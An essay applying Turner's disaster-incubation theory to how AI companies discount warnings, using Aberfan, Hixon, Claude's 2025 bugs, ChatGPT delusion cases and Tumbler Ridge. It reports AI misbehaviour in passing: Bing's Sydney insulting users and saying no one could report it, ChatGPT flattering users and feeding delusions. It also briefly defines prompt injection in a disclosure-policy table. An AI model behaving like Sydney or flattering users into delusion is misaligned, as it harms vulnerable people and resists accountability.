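# How Warning Signs from Outsiders Get Discounted Before AI Incidents

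## Turner's account of how disasters build up unnoticed

The theory of disaster incubation, from the sociology of accidents, holds that large disasters develop over years inside organisations, while signs of the danger pile up and the people who could act on them overlook or misunderstand them. The British sociologist Barry Turner (1937–1995) set it out in a 1976 article and a 1978 book, *Man-Made Disasters*. He repeatedly found that the organisation had disregarded earlier complaints about the danger from people outside it.

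Companies that build AI systems also receive warnings. Users report chatbots behaving badly and security researchers report vulnerabilities. Campaign groups publish complaints, and testers and employees raise doubts before a release. A company can fail to record a warning, misclassify it, doubt the person who sent it, or understand it and overrule it. Each is a form of discounting, which means giving a warning less weight than its content deserves. Turner's cases involved coal waste and railway crossings, but his question applies easily to AI companies. Chris Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* quotes it from the 1978 book: "What stops people from acquiring and using appropriate advance warning information" in time to prevent a disaster?

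### The inquiries and the stages

Turner worked from the reports of British public inquiries. After a major accident, the government could appoint a judge or senior lawyer to take evidence from everyone involved, and the reports record who knew what, and when, in far more detail than most organisations would volunteer. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared three of these reports, on the collapse of a coal tip at Aberfan in 1966, a collision at the Hixon level crossing in 1968 and a fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man in 1973. For the book, he widened the sample to inquiries covering eleven years.

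Turner's definition of a disaster is narrower than the everyday one. *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of UNESP lecture slides on the book's second edition, defines it as an event, concentrated in time and space, that threatens a society or a fairly self-sufficient part of one and has major unintended consequences because precautions that people had accepted as adequate collapse. An event with a high death toll therefore counts as a disaster only if it also shows people that they were wrong about how safe they were.

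The retrospective *Barry Turner* sets out the sequence that he found, which has six stages:

1. **Normal starting point.** People share beliefs about the world and its hazards, and they follow laws, codes and habits that fit those beliefs.
2. **Incubation period.** Discrepant events accumulate. These are events that do not fit what the organisation believes about its risks, and people either miss them or misunderstand them.
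3. **Precipitating event.** Some incident connects with the accumulated events and exposes a gap in defences that had seemed secure.
4. **Onset.** The direct and unanticipated consequences follow immediately.
5. **Rescue and salvage.** People revise their understanding quickly and roughly, enough to cope with the emergency.
6. **Cultural readjustment.** Inquiries report, and beliefs and precautions change to take account of what happened.

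Turner explained disasters mainly by what happens during the incubation period. He thought the last error before a disaster mattered relatively little, because so many other conditions were already in place by then. One person's mistake rarely destroys something people believed to be secure. That also takes time and the resources of large organisations.

In Turner's terms, the danger starts as an ill-structured problem, one with no agreed boundaries or owner. During the readjustment stage, the inquiry's recommendations turn it into a well-structured one. Readers of the inquiry report therefore see the problem in a tidy form that the people involved never saw.

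Because Turner read inquiries into failures, he also could not count the organisations that dismissed similar complaints and came to no harm. The American sociologist Charles Perrow later made this point about accident investigations in general, calling them "left censored". Although Turner's cases can show how a warning loses its force, they cannot be used to estimate how often an ignored warning ends in disaster.

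### What hides the danger during incubation

Turner sorted the features of the incubation period into four groups:

- Wrong assumptions lead people to miss or misunderstand events. The assumptions come from rigid institutional beliefs, from decoy problems and from disregard of outsiders' complaints.
- Information is hard to handle in complex situations. Messages get lost in noise, and strangers such as visitors and trespassers add to the hazard.
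- Breaches of precautions pass unnoticed, sometimes because the rules are out of date or people do not know them.
- People are reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down a danger as it emerges.

Turner's whole scheme is closely related to Diane Vaughan's later idea of the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to accept a risk as ordinary. Three features of Turner's scheme matter most for what happens to warnings, and they need more exact definitions.

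A decoy problem is a smaller or better-defined problem that draws attention away from a larger one when people work on it. The decoy is usually a real problem, and working on it is useful and often produces visible results, so the people doing that work can honestly believe they have dealt with the danger.

Disregard of outsiders' complaints occurs when people outside an organisation warn of a danger and the organisation does not act on the warning. Many complaints are mistaken, and rejecting those is not a failure. The term applies only when the complaint contained information that the organisation lacked or had not used. Turner classes this disregard among the wrong assumptions, which suggests that the problem lies less in the complaint than in what its recipients already believe about their own hazards and about the person complaining.

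People can also miss information without rejecting it. Noise, the mass of other messages, can hide the one that matters, and an ambiguous message lets a reader pick the harmless interpretation. Ansell reports that the sociologist Andrew Hopkins found five situations in Turner's work. The information may be completely unknown. People may note it without appreciating its importance, or hold the pieces without putting them together. They may fail to pass bad news up to senior managers. Or the information may not fit the existing categories. Choo (2008) similarly writes in *Organizational Disasters* that people filter out the warning signals of the incubation period or do not recognise them as warnings, and the problems go on building.

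### Aberfan

Aberfan is a mining village near Merthyr Tydfil in South Wales. The National Coal Board, the state body that ran Britain's mines, piled colliery waste on the mountainside above the village. On the morning of 21 October 1966 the newest heap, Tip 7, turned to liquid and ran down the slope into Pantglas Junior School and the houses nearby. It killed 144 people, 116 of them children.

The physical warning signs at Aberfan were visible. McLean (2009) recounts in *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath* that the tip stood on springs shown on the Ordnance Survey map, and that the tip complex had already slid in 1944 and 1963. Petley (2016) explains in *Aberfan* that Tip 7 rested partly on waste from earlier slides, which was weaker than fresh waste, and that water collecting inside the heap lowered its resistance to sliding until the slope gave way. Each earlier slide was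 a discrepant event in Turner's sense because it contradicted the belief that a tip stays where people put it.

The neighbours noticed the danger and warned about it. In his *1967 Speech on Aberfan Inquiry*, the MP David Gibson-Watt told the House of Commons that the council's deputy engineer had written the Board a series of letters in 1963 headed "Danger from coal slurry being tipped at the rear of the Pantglas Schools". According to Hansard (1967), the official record of Parliament, the local paper reported in 1964 that a councillor, Mrs Williams, had told the planning committee, "If the tip moved it could threaten the whole school."

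The complaints led only to a discussion about drains. Wikipedia's *Aberfan disaster* records at least eleven severe floods in the Pantglas area between 1952 and 1965, with black water that left a greasy film behind. The council and the Board met in early 1965, and the Board agreed to deal with clogged pipes and ditches, but it had not done so by October 1966.

This is an almost pure example of a decoy problem. The flooding was real, residents had complained about it, and two sets of officials could easily agree on a blocked pipe. The word "slurry" added to the confusion because it could mean either dirty water in the street or a moving mass of waste. Clearing the pipes would have kept the black water away, but the tip would still have been sitting on springs.

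Misunderstanding does not explain everything, because Mrs Williams's sentence about the tip and the school was clear. McLean writes that the Board's area civil engineer and area mechanical engineer were "at war", and that neither inspected the tip, although the mechanical engineer claimed to have done so after the council complained. After the 1963 slide, the Board stopped putting tailings, the fine waste from coal washing, on Tip 7 but kept dumping ordinary spoil there. So somebody had connected the slide with the waste but only partly acted on it.

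Knowledge of the danger also did not follow rank. Lord Robens, the Board's chairman, announced after the disaster that an unknown spring had caused it. Villagers replied that they had known about the spring all their lives.

In the readjustment that followed, the tribunal recommended that everyone treat tips as engineering structures, with site investigation beforehand and control afterwards. Hansard also records a plan to give local authorities a way to raise concerns. A council worried about a working tip would tell the Ministry of Power or the mines inspector, who would have to investigate. If the council was still unsatisfied, it could go to an independent arbiter. In 1963, Merthyr's engineers could only write to the body that owned the tip.

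### Hixon

A company had complained to British Railways before the Hixon accident. The main source is the Ministry of Transport's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the Accident at Hixon Level Crossing* (1968), which the barrister Brian Gibbens wrote after 41 days of hearings.

In the 1960s British Railways was replacing staffed gates with automatic half-barriers. An approaching train set off the lights and lowered the barriers, and a fast train could arrive 24 seconds after the lights began to flash. Nothing connected the crossing to the railway signals, so a train driver got no warning if a vehicle was stuck on the line. The safeguard was that anyone in charge of an exceptional or heavy load was supposed to telephone the signalman before crossing.

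On 8 November 1966 a lorry carrying a crane grounded on one of these crossings at Leominster. The lorry belonged to Robert Wynn and Sons, a firm that specialised in very large loads. The driver, James Horton, got it off the rail just as an express passed behind him. He told his employers, who wrote to British Railways on 19 November. Their letter included the essential facts that the trains worked the barriers, that an express arrived within seconds, and that nobody could stop it.

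An assistant general manager replied ten days later. He wrote that the possibility of vehicles stalling on a crossing had been considered and found "too remote" to take seriously, that the Ministry had approved the design, and that "the hazard was of your firm's making". He did not mention the telephone. Gibbens called the letter "remarkable for its arrogance and lack of insight", and thought that the later accident would in all probability not have happened if its writer had explained the telephone rule.

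On 6 January 1968, a Wynn transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer under police escort drove over the automatic level crossing at Hixon at about two miles an hour. It needed to go faster than six miles an hour to clear the crossing in time, and nobody had telephoned before it crossed. An express train hit it, and 11 people died and 40 were injured, according to Commercial Motor's *Wynn letter tells of earlier near-miss*.

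Gibbens judged the default of Wynn's own directors to be "the principal factor contributing to the disaster". They knew that one of their big loads took about a minute to cross a railway at walking pace, and their own letter gave the warning time as seven to ten seconds, but they never compared the two figures. They told him they had been thinking about vehicles that got stuck and had not considered the danger to one that kept moving slowly. "The penny did not drop," said one. The tone of the railway's reply annoyed them and seemed to close the discussion, and they did not pursue the matter. They gave their drivers no instruction, even about stalling.

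The firm still had some interest in the crossings, since Commercial Motor reports that before the accident it had asked British Railways for details and a map of the automatic ones. But it only started putting a note on every driver's route about contacting the signal box after the accident. The rude reply therefore meant that British Railways learned nothing from the warning and that the people who had sent it stopped thinking about it.

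Decoy problems distracted both the officials and the drivers. Gibbens found that the officials who fixed the warning time were "obsessed" with motorists who might grow impatient and zig-zag round the barriers, so they kept the wait as short as they could without asking how long the slowest vehicle would need. The driver at Hixon was worried about the overhead electric cables and slowed to a crawl so that his crew could judge the clearance by eye. This kept him on the crossing longer, where a train was the greater danger. A month earlier, another Wynn driver had his police escort ring the signalman at the same crossing, but that call was also about the cables.

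The information was scattered. One part of the Ministry of Transport knew how the crossings worked, and another authorised the journeys of huge, slow vehicles. A senior official told the inquiry that the two pieces of knowledge "had to come together in one person's mind", and they did not. The Ministry had sent its technical requirements to police forces and to the hauliers' trade association. The telephone rule was on the sixth page, among details meant for railway engineers, and the short explanatory note for lay readers left it out. This is a clear example of what Turner calls "noise". In fairness to the officials, such loads were rare. Vehicles of this class made 850 journeys in 1967, in a country with 13 million registered vehicles.

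### Misread and overridden warnings

Turner limited incubation to discrepant events that people misperceive or do not perceive at all, though later users of his theory tend to forget this. The theory was not built to explain cases where someone sees a danger clearly and responds badly. Turner wrote that if the only thing that went wrong was a bad response to a recognised warning, people would more probably call the event an accident than a disaster (1978, p. 88, quoted in the retrospective on his work).

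Two kinds of warning follow from this limit. A misread warning is one that the organisation received but did not understand. An overridden warning is one that it understood but treated as less important than another aim, such as meeting a release date. The two can look identical from the outside, because in both cases a letter arrives and nothing changes. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the recipients thought before the harm occurred, including whether they wrote the danger down in their own words, weighed it against something else, or filed the letter under a different problem, such as drains.

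Misread and overridden warnings need different remedies. Better categories, clearer notices and people whose job is to connect scattered facts can all help with misread warnings. They do little when a warning is overridden, because the decision-makers already have the information. The remedy then has to change who decides, or what consequences decision-makers face for a bad decision.

Real cases do not always fit one category. On Gibbens's evidence, the slow-vehicle danger at Hixon was mostly misread. British Railways officials had known since 1964 that slow vehicles were a special problem at these crossings, but they pictured a driver who might need help and did not realise that there was a risk of a serious accident every time one crossed. The danger of stalling is harder to classify. The manager's reply shows that somebody had thought about it and judged it too unlikely to matter, so the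 risk was recognised but badly estimated. In 1966 the Ministry's route section considered mentioning automatic crossings in the routes it prescribed for abnormal loads, but decided against it without seeing the danger. The head of the division conceded that this had not been "a decision in great depth".

The engineer at Aberfan who falsely claimed to have made an inspection fits Turner's account least well. He may have misunderstood the council's warning, or he may not have thought about it enough to form any understanding of it.

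Turner also saw that organisations do not always misread warnings innocently. He wrote that powerful organisations can specify which hazards they recognise and which precautions they think necessary. They can therefore, deliberately or not, define hazards so that an awkward warning never counts as being about one.

### Who is an outsider to an AI company

Turner used "outsiders" to mean people outside the organisation, such as the residents of Aberfan or a haulier writing to a railway. For an AI company, the obvious equivalents are users, independent security researchers, journalists and campaign groups. They can't see most of what happens inside the company and take no part in its decisions.

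Employees are a borderline case between insiders and outsiders. An engineer who thinks a model is not ready for release knows the system, can read internal documents and can speak to managers directly, so the company can hardly dismiss her as ignorant of the product. She is an insider on Turner's definition. But she may have no more say over the release date than a user does, and her job depends on the people she is warning. Horton was in a similar position at Wynn. His employers believed his account and wrote to British Railways about it, but it was up to them whether to tell their other drivers, and they did not.

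The term "outsider" can include such cases if it means anyone without a say in the decision that a warning concerns, which is broader than what Turner meant. But almost nobody in a large company has a say in any given decision, so using the term loosely would make nearly every warning an outsider's warning and explain nothing. The broader definition is useful only where the lack of a say affected what happened to the warning.

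Contracted testers are even closer to the line between insiders and outsiders. AI companies use red teams to look for harmful or unsafe behaviour in a system, usually before release. Some red-teamers are employees and others are outside specialists. Unlike the council at Aberfan, contracted testers have been asked for bad news. But the company chooses what they may examine and for how long, and it decides what to do about their findings.

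A company with millions of users cannot investigate everything they send, so uninvited reports must also get through triage, in which the company sorts reports by urgency and decides which to investigate. Merthyr's letters at least went to people responsible for the tip. A user's report may first go through a form with fixed categories, and if the company misfiles it, nobody who could have understood it will read it.

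## User reports that are hard to tell from noise

The council at Merthyr sent the Coal Board a few letters about one tip, but a chatbot company has to find warnings among far more messages. The New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week. If one user in 8,000 complained in a given week, OpenAI would receive 100,000 complaints.

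Many of those complaints would concern familiar things, such as a wrong answer, a refusal, a slow reply or a bill. A new fault is harder to spot than a known one because nobody has a name for it, and each user describes whatever symptom they saw. Chatbots also give different answers to the same question, so a user can get a bad answer from a system that is working normally, and an engineer who tries the same question on a faulty system can get a good one.

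### An invented example

Suppose a company receives 100,000 complaints a week, and 50 of them are about a new and serious fault. (All the numbers here are invented.) The company's automatic filter flags 90% of the complaints about the fault and 1% of the rest.

| | Complaints received | Complaints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| About the new fault | 50 | 45 |
| About anything else | 99,950 | about 1,000 |
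| Total | 100,000 | about 1,045 |

Only 45 of the 1,045 flagged complaints, or about 4%, concern the fault. The filter catches nine in ten of the real reports and wrongly flags only one in a hundred of the other complaints, but there are so many others that 1% of them is still a thousand. An employee who reads the flagged complaints will find about 22 false alarms for every real report, and might reasonably decide within a few days that the filter doesn't work.

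If the filter flags complaints about the same fault from two unconnected users, the probability that the fault is real and serious rises from 4% to about 80%. Before the filter runs, the odds that a complaint is about a real, serious fault are 50 to 99,950, or 1 to 1,999. The filter flags 90% of complaints about such faults and 1% of the rest, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90. That gives 90 to 1,999, which is the same 4%. If the error rates are the same for the second complaint, its flag multiplies the odds by 90 again, to 8,100 to 1,999, or about 80%. A third such complaint would raise the probability above 99%.

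### When a report is worth investigating

Whether 4% is high enough to act on depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *c* the cost of a needless investigation and *m* the cost of missing a real fault. If the company investigates, it wastes *c* whenever there is no fault, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. If it does nothing, it loses *m* whenever the fault is real, and the expected cost is *pm*. Investigating is cheaper when *pm* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to:

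*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

If a missed fault costs nine times as much as a needless investigation, the company should investigate whenever the probability of a fault is above 10%. If it costs 99 times as much, the threshold falls to 1%. In the invented example, a single flagged complaint is worth investigating only if *m* is more than about 22 times *c*. After the second flag, an investigation is worthwhile even if *m* is as low as a quarter of *c*.

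The rule assumes that the company has enough staff to investigate everything above the threshold and that someone has estimated *m*. For a fault nobody has seen before, that estimate is a guess, and people who already believe the product is safe will probably guess low. The wrong assumptions Turner describes can therefore affect the decision even if the arithmetic is correct.

### Linking reports, and when the links mislead

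The easiest way to improve on 4% is to group complaints about the same thing. Suppose that the 1,000 false alarms fall at random among 10,000 narrow descriptions, such as "it stopped halfway through a function when I asked for code". About 47 descriptions would collect two or more false alarms by chance, and only one or two would collect three or more. The real fault would have 45 reports under its description, so anyone who counted would see it at once. Someone who read every flagged complaint carefully, but one at a time, would still have to give each a 4% chance of reporting a real fault, because the evidence is in the number of matching complaints.

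This works only if the descriptions are narrow. If the company sorted the 100,000 complaints into 20 broad categories, each would hold about 5,000, and 50 extra complaints about "bad answers" would be a rise of 1%, well within ordinary variation.

A company could instead investigate 100 flagged complaints picked at random, which would have about a 99% chance of including at least one real report. That is a decent alternative if an investigator can confirm the fault from a single complaint, but much less useful if the fault is intermittent.

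The 80% figure also depends on the two reports being independent. Suppose a user posts a complaint on a forum, and other users read it and start to notice the same thing in their own chats. If this copying raises the chance of a false second flag from 1% to 20%, the second flag multiplies the odds by only 4.5, and the probability rises to about 17%. If the second complaint is a pure copy, it adds nothing and the probability stays at 4%. The filter can cause the same problem if a particular phrase triggers it by mistake, because it will then flag everyone who uses that phrase.

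A company that traces a thousand complaints back to one post still has one report, which may be correct. But the company can easily dismiss that report because the other complaints only repeated it.

### Three faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, reported that its answers were getting worse. They were right, and Anthropic eventually found three separate faults in the systems that ran the model. This was a quality problem rather than a safety incident, but it shows that a company can receive many correct complaints and still take weeks to find the cause.

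InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarise the technical account that Anthropic published that September:

- **Routing error.** The system sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, one of the company's models.
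- **Corrupted output.** Wrongly configured servers put odd characters or broken code into some answers. This affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
- **Compiler bug.** A hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, made the system choose poorer output too often. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

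Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of the incident, dates the earliest trouble with Sonnet 4 to 5 August and the fix to 4 September. The fault affected only a small percentage of requests at first, then got worse from 29 August. On 9 September the company believed it had found two faults, and it was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1.

According to Anthropic, the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which created "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Users were reporting three faults under one broad description, that Claude had got worse. Sorting the complaints by model and hardware might have separated the faults. But Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and tries to give the same quality on all of them, so users had no reason to know which chip had produced an answer,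 even though that was the most useful detail they could have reported.

The complaints also had another possible explanation. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, wrote that the service had already had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. By late August, according to The Decoder, developers were sharing examples of bad answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected that Anthropic was throttling the model or had secretly changed it. These complaints were no longer independent, and Anthropic denied the rumoured cause. A user could easily be right that the answers had got worse but wrong about why. A company that responds only to the accusation about the cause can fail to address the part of the complaint that is correct.

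Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the faults promptly, but user complaints eventually helped the company identify and isolate the bugs. In its log, the company thanked users for their "detailed community reports". The detail probably mattered, because engineers can more easily match a report with others if it names the model, the time and the exact output.

Afterwards Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, quality checks in more places, and better tools for investigating users' feedback without giving up their privacy. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company seemed to have no unit tests (small automatic checks that one piece of code gives the right result) and was simply planning to rely more on evaluations of the whole model. His criticism is fair for the compiler bug, because a company that catches a fault like that in its own code does not need users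 to notice it.

### Emails from people who were pleased

Unlike the Claude users' complaints, some reports about ChatGPT came as praise. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a wave of emails from people thrilled with ChatGPT. The senders said that it understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the emails one of the first signs that the chatbot was destabilising some of its users. They later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died.

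A filter for complaints would probably miss an email from someone whom a chatbot had convinced that they had made a great discovery, because they would have nothing to complain about. The more convinced they were, the happier their email would sound. By contrast, when an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, annoyed users protested immediately and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

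Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that this put the new behaviour "on our radar as something we should be paying attention to". But the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search chats for signs of psychological distress. The leaders had no count of how many conversations were like those in the emails.

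In March, as the emails were arriving, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a second piece of evidence. They had analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, since unhappy people may also talk to a chatbot more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the study's safety researchers considered prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea was set aside for months, until reports came in of how badly some users had suffered.

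The study and the emails came from different sources, so together they were stronger evidence than either alone, but nobody seems to have treated them that way at the time. On this evidence, the emails were mostly a misread warning, in that the leaders noticed something odd but did not see how serious it was. However, Kwon was speaking after the harm had become public, and may have remembered the emails as more of a warning than they seemed when they arrived.

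The problem was also rare enough to escape casual checks. After OpenAI released GPT-5 as its new default model in August 2025, the company analysed a sample of conversations and found that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, someone reading the chats of 1,000 random users would have about an even chance of finding no one with these signs. Yet 0.07% of 800 million users is 560,000 people. The figure for March may have been different, because GPT-5 flattered users less than the previous model did. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies have suggested that 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking.

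Even a deliberate warning about this problem could be hard to assess. A user posted *I'd like to speak with the openAI safety or alignment teams* on OpenAI's community forum, fearing that newer models would "cause instability in many users". The user admitted to having "no particular expertise", had put a lot of emotional energy into mapping the problem, and worried about how a stranger would interpret the chat logs without an explanation. A support worker could not tell from the post alone whether the user had found the fault or was suffering from it, but either would have been a reason to read the logs.

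### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at a school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar wrote about scenarios involving gun violence. An automated system flagged the messages, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real-world violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

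OpenAI said it reported users to the police only when it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time. O'Leary (2026) also stressed the privacy of people who use ChatGPT responsibly. The company told the Journal it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family.

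Those harms make up *c* in the decision rule. When *m* is a massacre, the threshold *c*/(*c* + *m*) can be very low, so requiring credible and imminent planning looks too strict. But many people write about gun violence, including novelists, gamers and angry teenagers. If one in 10,000 flagged users went on to attack someone, reporting all of them would send the police to 9,999 harmless people for each attacker. After the attack, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) for more openness about how companies make such decisions, rather than more reports to the police.

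The police may fail to prevent an attack even after someone reports it. If they can stop only a fraction *e* of the attacks that they hear about, the threshold rises to *c*/(*c* + *em*). At Tumbler Ridge this fraction is very uncertain. According to the Journal, local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. They might have learned little from a call by OpenAI, or they might have taken her much more seriously. The British Columbia government, which sued OpenAI in September 2026, is more confident. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, quotes its assertion that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police force, "could have prevented the tragedy".

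As at Hixon, different organisations held different parts of the information. OpenAI had the messages, and the police knew about the guns and her mental health. A referral would have put these facts together. Other evidence emerged only in the days after the attack, including a Roblox game she had made that simulated a mass shooting. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's reviewers had seen this evidence in June, though it makes the danger look obvious now.

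People still dispute what the reviewers concluded. British Columbia's attorney general, Sharma (2026), describes the messages as "explicit, flagged threats". In 30 complaints filed in September, people present at the shooting allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Kwon denied that the head of that team took part in the original decision or that public relations played any role. If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI overrode a warning from its own investigators. By OpenAI's account, it applied its standard and judged the risk too low to meet it. Internal documents might settle the dispute, but in October OpenAI went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner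 to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its reporting criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without ever mentioning a target, a weapon or a date, and that it would now report the account it banned in June. Altman later apologised to the town in a letter that Fortune (2026) quotes.

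O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to help refine the new criteria "several months ago", which would be before the attack. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and did not get an answer. If they were in force by February, OpenAI had a standard that covered Van Rootselaar's account but had not applied it to the accounts it had already banned. Solomon asked for a check of this kind in March. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that he wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

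OpenAI also failed to link Van Rootselaar's two accounts. She opened the second after the ban. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered the second account only after the authorities had released her name. If it had linked the accounts earlier, reviewers could have read the new conversations knowing what the old ones said.

### What human readers can handle

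OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a chat can lead to a call to the police. Automated systems scan for signs of harmful activity, and trained reviewers read the flagged material and the surrounding conversation. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it. A small number of cases get a longer investigation, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Reviewers can correct false alarms, but they never see dangerous chats that the automated systems miss.

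The team of reviewers is small, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to deal with millions of messages and "cannot keep up". Suppose a very accurate system wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of 800 million users each week. That would produce 80,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, they would take more than 13,000 hours to read, or a full week's work for about 333 people. The flag rate and the reading time are invented, but both would have to be far lower for a tiny group to cope.

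Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, found that OpenAI was paying people to read users' prompts to improve its models. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, put their number in the hundreds. These contractors are not a safety team, and someone judging the quality of an answer may have no reason to ask whether the user is in danger. Still, the fact that OpenAI pays so many readers suggests that the size of its safety team is partly a choice about spending.

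More reviewers would not have solved the problem at Tumbler Ridge, however. The system flagged the account, people read the messages, and about a dozen employees discussed them. But they lacked knowledge of the user's life outside the chat, and the company's threshold did not account for a dangerous user who left out the details of a plan.

In a post about its legal fight with the New York Times over users' chats, OpenAI says it plans to encrypt messages so that not even the company can read them. Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, might reach a small team of reviewers. This would protect users' privacy, but it would also make it harder for a person to notice a kind of harm that nobody had thought to program the systems to find, like the delusions of early 2025.

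ChatGPT can now also carry a short safety summary from one conversation into later ones, so it does not have to judge each message alone. In its own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI found that safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary would carry into every later conversation that used it, so several alarming signs about one user could all come from the same mistake.

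## Reports for which the company has no category or channel

A company can fail to act on a report that is clear, correct and easy to tell from noise because the sender had to put it on a form designed for something else. Information that does not fit existing categories was one of the five situations Hopkins found in Turner's work. AI companies took most of their categories from software security, where people have spent decades working out how outsiders should report bugs. A flaw report is broader than a bug report because it covers any harmful or unreliable behaviour by an AI system, whether or not there is a security hole.

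### Finding somewhere to send it

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user wrote on Microsoft's public support forum that a chatbot called Sydney was misbehaving. Microsoft was testing Sydney in its search engine, Bing, in some countries. The user pasted in several insulting replies, including the chatbot's answer to a threat to report it: "You cannot report me to anyone." Companies run such forums for questions that another customer or a support agent can answer, such as how to recover a password, so a product team has no particular reason to look there for a warning about its next release.

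Few people noticed the post until after Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023. Within days, users and journalists were publishing conversations in which the chatbot threatened people or declared its love for them, and on 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. It is not publicly known whether anyone working on Bing had seen the post by then. Microsoft later said that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had tested since 2020 with earlier models, so the November fault may have been different from the February one. But the user had described the same kind of behaviour more than two months before the launch, in a place where it was easy to miss.

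People who find a flaw now have more places to report it, but many companies still offer no way to do so. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no public channel at 96 of them (36%), not even an email address. About 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports, and 16% had a formal programme that accepted reports but didn't pay for them. The other 21 companies gave only a contact address.

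Even experts struggle to choose between existing channels. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels or could not tell which one applied. OpenAI had one form for vulnerabilities and another for harmful content, and some problems fit either form. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

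The forms also vary in length, from seven fields to 53. Long forms put people off, but short ones can omit details an engineer needs to reproduce the problem. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know the model, its version, the product the sender used to reach it and the sender's location. Of these details, most forms ask only for the model's name. That would have been little help with the three Claude faults of August 2025, which depended on the servers and chips running the model.

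Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models usually has to fill in a different form for each company. There is little evidence that AI developers pass such reports on to their competitors. A company may therefore never learn about a flaw in its own model if the person who found it reports it to a competitor and doesn't have the patience to fill in another form.

### What counts as a vulnerability

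In software security, a vulnerability normally lets an attacker do something the system's owner has forbidden, such as reading another customer's messages. The person who finds it can usually demonstrate it, and an engineer can then change the code to remove it.

Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies at all. Piao and colleagues counted how often those policies accepted or excluded each kind of problem:

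| Kind of problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the user has no permission for | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in text the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
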